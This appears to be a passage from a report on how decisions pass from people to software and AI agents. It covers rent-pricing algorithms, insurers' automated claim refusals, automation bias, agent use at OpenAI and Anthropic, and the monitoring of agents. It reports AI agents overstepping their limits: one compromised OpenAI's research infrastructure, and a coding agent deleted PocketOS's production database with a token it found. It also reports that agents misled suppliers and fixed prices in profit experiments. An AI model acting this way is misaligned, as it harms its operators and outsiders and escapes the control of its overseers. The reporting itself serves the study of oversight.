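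States have gone further than the federal settlement, which binds only RealPage. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several owners, and RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. Colorado's legislature passed a bill on rent-setting software, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025.

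### Many landlords, one supplier

When competitors hand their pricing to the same supplier, control over a market can become concentrated even though ownership is not. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim modelled, ownership of apartment buildings scored below 80 and management companies scored below 300. Pricing software scored nearly 3,000 in Seattle.

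A single decision at the supplier could therefore change rents in many buildings. Once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy, the software counted it as sold out and originally recommended 95% of the highest rent recently achieved for it. In 2022, according to the Department of Justice, RealPage changed the rule so that the software recommended the highest rent charged by competitors.

Lawyers call an arrangement in which one company links competitors a "hub and spokes." *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) applies the term to the allegations against RealPage. Better human review inside each firm would not have solved the problem. A careful manager could check whether a recommended rent would make money for her building, and it might well have. But she could not see what happened when hundreds of other managers accepted similar advice,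 and tenants bore the cost.

None of this required advanced AI. YieldStar combined statistical forecasts with human-written rules, and Calder-Wang and Kim's evidence comes from the years when YieldStar and LRO were the main products. Language models that set prices raise a further concern because they may coordinate without sharing a supplier.

### Whether landlords lost control

Landlords could have overridden the software, narrowed its limits or cancelled it, so they did not lose control in the sense used here. Most chose to keep it, and RealPage's customers renewed at an average rate of 96.6% in 2020. However, Calder-Wang and Kim note that dropping such software can mean reorganising staff.

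The complaint also suggests that many landlords liked the results. One told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months and brought its competitors' rents up too. Landlords also exchanged information without the software. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of 15 landlords told each other their plans for raising rents and cutting discounts. Prosecutors picked these examples to win a case, but the examples show landlords using software to do something they already wanted to do.

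That is less clear for landlords who wanted to fill apartments and kept receiving recommendations to raise the rent. They could refuse each price but not switch off the rule behind it. Calder-Wang and Kim also suggest that rents could have risen by accident. A crude statistical analysis can underestimate how many tenants leave when the rent goes up, and software that relies on it will recommend too high a price. A landlord might not notice the mistake if neighbouring landlords were making it too, because tenants would have nowhere cheaper to go. This is conjecture, and it would not explain the guardrails, which RealPage's staff designed.

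The case also complicates the argument that competition pushes firms to take people out of decisions. Some landlords feared falling behind, and one said it gave them "chills" to imagine competing without YieldStar. But if the software worked by coordinating rents, it was profitable because it weakened competition. A landlord who left could then have filled its building by charging slightly less than its neighbours. Governments could therefore intervene without making landlords less efficient. Under the federal settlement, a landlord may still let RealPage's software change its rents automatically, but only within limits the landlord has chosen.

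## Insurance claims refused with little human review

Many American states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before refusing to pay for treatment on medical grounds. The doctor's signature is supposed to show that somebody with medical training considered the patient. Policyholders have sued two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealthcare, claiming that software made the decisions instead.

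### Cigna's batches of refusals

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), using internal records and interviews with former employees. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the list and marked mismatches for refusal. A Cigna doctor then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 of them.

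Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor signed 121,000 of the refusals, and two others signed more than 80,000 and 63,000. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases each had handled.

The system changed which claims were worth refusing. An ordinary refusal, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It added the test after its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Paying a doctor to read each file would probably have cost more than that, so refusing the test made financial sense only if nobody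 read the files.

Cigna used its PxDx system to refuse payment for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician, who then received a $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. His case doesn't show how often the system's list was wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it only identified claims the company had a right to refuse.

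Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings with the right diagnosis codes, and it denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. But the company would not explain the numbers on the scorecards, which former Cigna doctors said counted only refusals. ProPublica also reported that a congressional committee asked for documents in May 2023. Policyholders sued in California, and according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

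PxDx did not need AI because people had written the list. They held real authority over the claims, while the doctors who signed the refusals had only formal authority. Cigna kept control, since its managers could change the list at any time, but patients lost the independent medical judgement that a doctor's signature implied.

### UnitedHealth's predicted stays

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Many patients need time in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, which manages this care. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing their age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with those of earlier patients.

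*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a 2019 case in which the software predicted that a patient would need a 16.6-day stay. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused on the 17th day to keep covering the stay.

The lead plaintiff in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, is the estate of a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs' allegations are in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), and UnitedHealth Group's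 most recent response is in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

| The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth answers |
|---|---|
| nH Predict replaces doctors in deciding when to stop paying. | Only doctors refuse coverage, and they do not rely on nH Predict. |
| Managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. | It denies this. |
| The company disciplined and dismissed staff who departed from the prediction. | It denies this. |
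| Patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, so the software has a 90% error rate. | It denies this and says the figure seems to describe the whole market. |

The alleged 1% target, which the plaintiffs took from the health news site STAT, matters most for human control. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so staff would have almost no room for judgement if managers applied the target to each patient. They would have more room if the target applied to the average stay, because they could offset long stays with short ones.

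According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review the case next. Even on this account, the prediction influences when a doctor first considers ending payment. The doctor may still judge the case independently, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

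Software can also influence doctors' decisions without making them. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to internal minutes obtained by the Senate investigators, cases took less time and staff refused more of them. The explanation given in the minutes is that earlier reviewers had missed evidence. Alternatively, the tool may have drawn attention to reasons for refusing and away from reasons for approving. The minutes do not report whether the additional refusals were correct, so either explanation is possible.

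UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. The timing suggests that naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, may have contributed to the increase, but the company told the investigators that nH Predict did not decide admissions.

No court has yet ruled on what nH Predict did. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that UnitedHealthcare broke its contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised human review.

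The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators. These documents may show whether the 1% target existed. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected policyholders. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

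### What appeals can and cannot measure

The 90% figure, even if accurate, cannot be an error rate, because patients choose which refusals to appeal. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) provides better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examines requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, reports that the insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

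Patients challenged 180 of every 1,000 refusals and won 171 of those challenges. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong, and the true share could be far higher because nobody tested the 820 unchallenged ones. But some reversals may have followed new medical records that the first reviewer never had.

UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, reported that naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that handled their own and 9% for other contractors. But these figures concern admissions, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admissions in May 2023. If that is true, the figures show a problem with the company's first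 reviews that nH Predict did not cause.

The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but this figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients in Medicare Advantage appealed 11.5% of refusals that year. Most refusals still stand because nobody contests them, so an insurer can save money on a wrong refusal if the patient does not appeal. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals they would win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct its mistakes early or to identify patients who would not appeal.

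### How often reviewers miss a machine's mistakes

Cigna's doctors had little chance of catching errors in files they did not open. Reviewers who do look at a case may still defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. Psychologists distinguish two forms. A reviewer may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The best experiments on following wrong advice come from medicine.

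In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. All the physicians were free to ignore the advice, and all had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because no group worked without AI, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice.

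In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

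Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%.

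Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that a reviewer needs, as Mitchell and colleagues feared. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

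All these studies involved clinicians trying to make a correct diagnosis. An insurer's doctor works for a company that gains from refusing claims, so the same rates may not apply to insurers' doctors. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that including a qualified person is enough to catch most of a machine's errors.

### Conditions under which review works

People sometimes catch software's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software estimated how much danger a child was in. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores. The staff who decided which calls to investigate were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. They could look at the details of the call and the family's records, so they had a way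 to notice that a score made no sense, unlike a Cigna doctor who saw only a list of mismatches.

Reviewers also need something to add to the software's assessment. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people alone did better than the AI. A doctor who can examine a patient or telephone the nursing facility may do better than the software, but one who sees only the data the software has already processed may not.

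The point at which reviewers see the AI's suggestion also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making participants think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them decide for themselves first. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced it most, and a firm that wants fast decisions may dislike them too.

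Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the AI without much extra work or fear of punishment. Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions and required some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. This extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. RealPage's rule that managers justify each refusal could have had the same effect, and so could the threat of discipline that the plaintiffs allege at naviHealth. In the study, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a firm that chooses reviewers who are enthusiastic about AI may get worse reviews.

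An insurer could test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. How often reviewers overrule the software is less informative on its own, since a low rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are not checking its decisions.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do, such as reliably spotting a bad recommendation. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will supervise it, and when the system does harm, the supervisor gets the blame instead of the people who chose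 the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review its case. He wrote about governments, but his argument fits insurers well. A rule that a doctor must sign every refusal gives a company a reason to collect signatures, which may cost it much less than making good decisions.

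However, dropping the requirement for human review would make it harder for patients to challenge refusals in court. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case can still sue because the company promised that people would decide. Without that promise, they would have to show that the decisions themselves were wrong, and the judge held that Medicare law largely prevents them from doing that in this lawsuit. A requirement for human review can therefore help patients even when the review is poor, provided that a court can examine what the reviewers did.

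### What insurers must do in the United States

Medicare's rules now limit how insurers use predictions like those of nH Predict. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to predict how long someone will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. The agency proposed further safeguards for AI later that year but left them out of the rule it adopted in April 2025.

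California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to the health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances and what the treating doctor recommended. The state can inspect software used in these reviews, which may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

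SB 1120 covers simple algorithms as well as AI, and reviews after treatment as well as before. Signing a batch of refusals without opening any of the files would therefore break the law. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a doctor who opened each file and barely read it would be harder to catch. Federal law also limits SB 1120, because states have little power over Medicare Advantage or over health plans that employers fund themselves.

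### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

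Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI critically and still followed bad advice. The requirements about authority and support address the causes of weak review more directly, because a company that punished staff for departing from a prediction would struggle to claim that it had given them authority or support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include dismissing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list covers setting prices and assessing risks in health and life insurance, but does not clearly cover a private insurer's refusal of a claim. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so a European insurer could probably run a system like PxDx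 without having to comply with Article 14.

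## AI agents in ordinary companies and at AI developers

The software that set rents and sorted insurance claims made one kind of decision repeatedly. An AI agent can take on a whole job, such as finding a fault in a program, repairing it and testing the repair, making many small choices along the way. Estimates of how much firms have handed to AI differ widely because they count different things. A retailer whose staff draft adverts with a chatbot is using AI. If an agent writes the adverts and sends them out, the retailer has delegated a task. If the agent also chooses what to sell, how much to spend or whom to hire, the retailer has delegated decisions about goals, money or people. A firm could lose control by delegating even a few such decisions if nobody checks them, though it could delegate thousands of tasks and still keep control.

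### What business surveys measure

The share of American companies with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to US Census Bureau figures cited in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of large companies' public documents. Among American businesses of all sizes, the share was 22%. A firm counts as a user whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or a team of agents places its orders. If firms answered accurately, no more than 42% of the larger ones could have delegated anything to AI agents, and the true share was presumably much lower. The OECD's survey of managers gave far higher figures for American firms because it included software without any AI.

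AI is more widespread among the largest companies. Of the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value, 96 use it in their products, services or own operations, according to their public statements. But companies have reasons to advertise their use of AI, and these statements rarely show whether an agent makes any decisions.

AI developers publish more detailed figures. They get new models first and their staff know how to use them, so they are probably further along in adopting AI agents than other firms. Their figures are best read as an early sign of what other companies might do.

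### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

In September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, the agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. However, running time measures only activity, so it includes hours that agents spend on approaches that have no chance of working.

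A more useful measure is how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates this for tasks that researchers delegated:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

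Part of the improvement since March may have come from researchers learning which jobs suit an agent, though the models also got stronger. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks shifted over the period. The percentages also leave out the work that researchers kept for themselves, so an agent that finishes 46% of the tasks it receives may be doing much less than 46% of the research.

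Monitoring affects who has real authority over a training run, because the people who decide whether to stop it rely on reports about it. If an agent watches the run and writes the report, the researcher keeps the right to decide, but the agent holds most of the information, as the subordinate does in Aghion and Tirole's model. A researcher whose agent gets one monitoring task in five wrong, or needs help with it, has good reason to check the run herself. That reason will weaken if the success rate keeps rising.

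### What people at OpenAI still decide

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its data offer some support for this, since high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output when the company sorted that output by type of work. But the company measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. Token counts are a poor guide to importance, because a recommendation to abandon a project fits in one sentence while a program may take thousands of tokens.

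The record of human interventions is better evidence. The agents needed steering, especially on harder work. In the months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Agents seem to have begun supplying ideas as well as labour. In interviews for the November report, researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. One had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

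OpenAI's managers also showed in July that they could take back control. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Some of the other research resumed under stronger controls.

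A later restriction had less effect on the total amount of work. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers switched to other models, and the increase in computing power for those models made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI had stopped some uses of one model without slowing the company much, which resembles Critch's point about shutting down a single company's AI.

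A two-week pause also doesn't show that a company could sustain a long one. The weekend OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His appeal to the whole industry fits the argument that a firm risks falling behind if it slows down alone.

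A long pause would also be harder if staff came to depend on agents. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This measures how much researchers value the agents but does not prove they have forgotten how to work without them. Still, a manager who wanted to withdraw the agents would meet more resistance than a year earlier.

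### Work that Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimates that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude made all the decisions while diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair, then asked an engineer to decide whether to put the repair into use.

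*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work measured, but none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic compiled a sample of about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July, and Claude researched how staff did them. A separate copy of Claude then rated how much AI contributed, so the 26% figure is partly based on Claude's assessment of its own work.

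Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. One assessment shows how hard that can be. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusually broad access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), probably mostly because of AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

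### What happens to review when output doubles

Agents that produce more work also give people more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling their output with AI, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. The company reached the target in April 2026, and by then it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

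| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a colleague reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a colleague wrote comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the company before the target, there were about 310 afterwards, while the number of people who reviewed them grew by half. At the rates in the table, colleagues would have reviewed about 211 of the 310, more than twice the original 89, but the number that no colleague reviewed would have risen from 11 to 99.

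Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may mean the code was good, or it may reflect the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

The quality of the code did not obviously decline. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and fixes after merging did not become more common. The software may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many. But reversals are a coarse measure, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change. Reviews also teach colleagues how the code works. A company could be losing that knowledge for a long time before the loss showed in any statistic, and would need it most if it wanted to take the work back from AI.

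This company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on how much its developers could spend on it, so He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound. AI may not have caused the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimate that AI raised a typical user's output by about 46%, well short of a doubling. That estimate is uncertain because the developers chose how much to use AI.

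Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that hardly changed after early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. The review rate fell below 30% for people the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once. Even before coding agents existed, colleagues reviewed only about half of these people's work.

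At Anthropic, software does most of the checking for dangerous behaviour. One system inspects agents' actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion actions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system checks records of finished work, flags about 100,000 a week for further examination, and passes the roughly 50 with the highest priority to people. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged record, the company would need about 200 full-time reviewers. The arrangement makes sense, but people see only the records that the software ranks as most worrying. To find out what it misses, they would also have to read some records that it ranked low or never flagged.

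### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X, as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It used a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the live data customers relied on and the backups stored with it.

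The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, according to the AI Incident Database. Its task did not involve live data. When it found that some login details did not match, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to fix the problem. It used a token it had come across, a piece of text that works like a password. The Verge reported in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such deletions. Nobody had authorised the agent to delete the database, but Railway's system accepted the token.

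The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and halted some customers' businesses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. An OECD incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but an AI system wrote that summary, which is dated only three days after the deletion. Later accounts agree that PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

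When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behaviour. The Verge also advised readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot. But if the agent did have those rules, they were instructions that nothing enforced.

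An ordinary safeguard would have been a token limited to its intended job. Engineers call this least privilege and apply it to employees as well as software. A copy of the recent data somewhere the token could not reach would have made the mistake much less damaging. Crane blamed failures by two suppliers, but PocketOS also had a token without knowing what it could do, and a careless employee could have done the same damage with it.

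Human review would have helped only if the system had waited for approval, since nobody can step in within nine seconds. As at Knight Capital, the effective safeguard would have been a limit that people set beforehand and software enforced. PocketOS lost control of one action for a few seconds and then spent more than a day dealing with the result. Its people kept control of the company throughout, but they needed Railway's help to undo what the agent had done.

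### What large companies tell the public

A company worried about losing control to AI might be expected to warn its investors. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They looked for mentions of 24 risks, including "loss of human agency", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the results.

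| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| AI that people cannot understand or explain | 19% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| AI acting against human goals or values | 2% |

All four companies that mentioned loss of human agency were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. None of the 100 smaller companies mentioned it. Each of those represents nine companies, so Saeri and colleagues estimate that 0.4% of the largest 1,000 acknowledge the risk, though the true figure could be as high as 3.1%.

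The other companies do not necessarily ignore the danger. A firm may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or mention one and do nothing. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some precaution about AI and 68 named at least one specific risk. Some may also see little to disclose. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents has not delegated a key decision, and its annual report is mainly for investors, who may see less human involvement as a saving.

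This omission is more surprising among companies that build general-purpose AI. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals. The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately owned when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025.

Anthropic has since made a much more specific disclosure. When it applied to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold. The disclosure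 covers how fast the company's work is speeding up, but not which decisions people still make.

### How far decisions have moved

The decision that has most clearly moved away from people is whether finished work is good enough to use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, no other employee looked at about a third of the changes, although a developer still submitted each one. Decisions about goals have moved much less. OpenAI's staff still choose what to research, and they were able to stop training in July.

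The figures do not measure how often agents choose suppliers, set budgets or select staff, and other managers may not use agents as software developers do. Code is unusually easy to hand to an agent because developers can test a program within minutes and restore the previous version if it fails, whereas a company may need months to learn that it has hired the wrong person.

Even complete records of who approved what would leave it unclear who really controlled a decision. If a researcher picks one of three experiments that an agent proposed, she makes the decision, but the agent chose her options. The same is true of a director who asks an AI system for options before a vote. A company could learn more by occasionally having people draw up their own options before they see the agent's, and recording how often they would have done something else.

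## Experiments on AI agents told to make money

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people choose what most agents work on and judge the results. Other researchers have put agents in charge of a business, usually a simulated one, and told them to earn as much as they can with almost no supervision. The simulated businesses have no employees who might refuse an order. Critics of corporations claim that an organisation pursuing profit will harm outsiders whenever it gains by doing so, and these experiments test whether that holds for AI. If it does, the agents should mislead suppliers, keep money they owe customers and fix prices when nothing stops them. Several leading models have done all three, though the model that earned the most never lied.

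### A year with a vending machine

Vending-Bench is a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents handle long tasks. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

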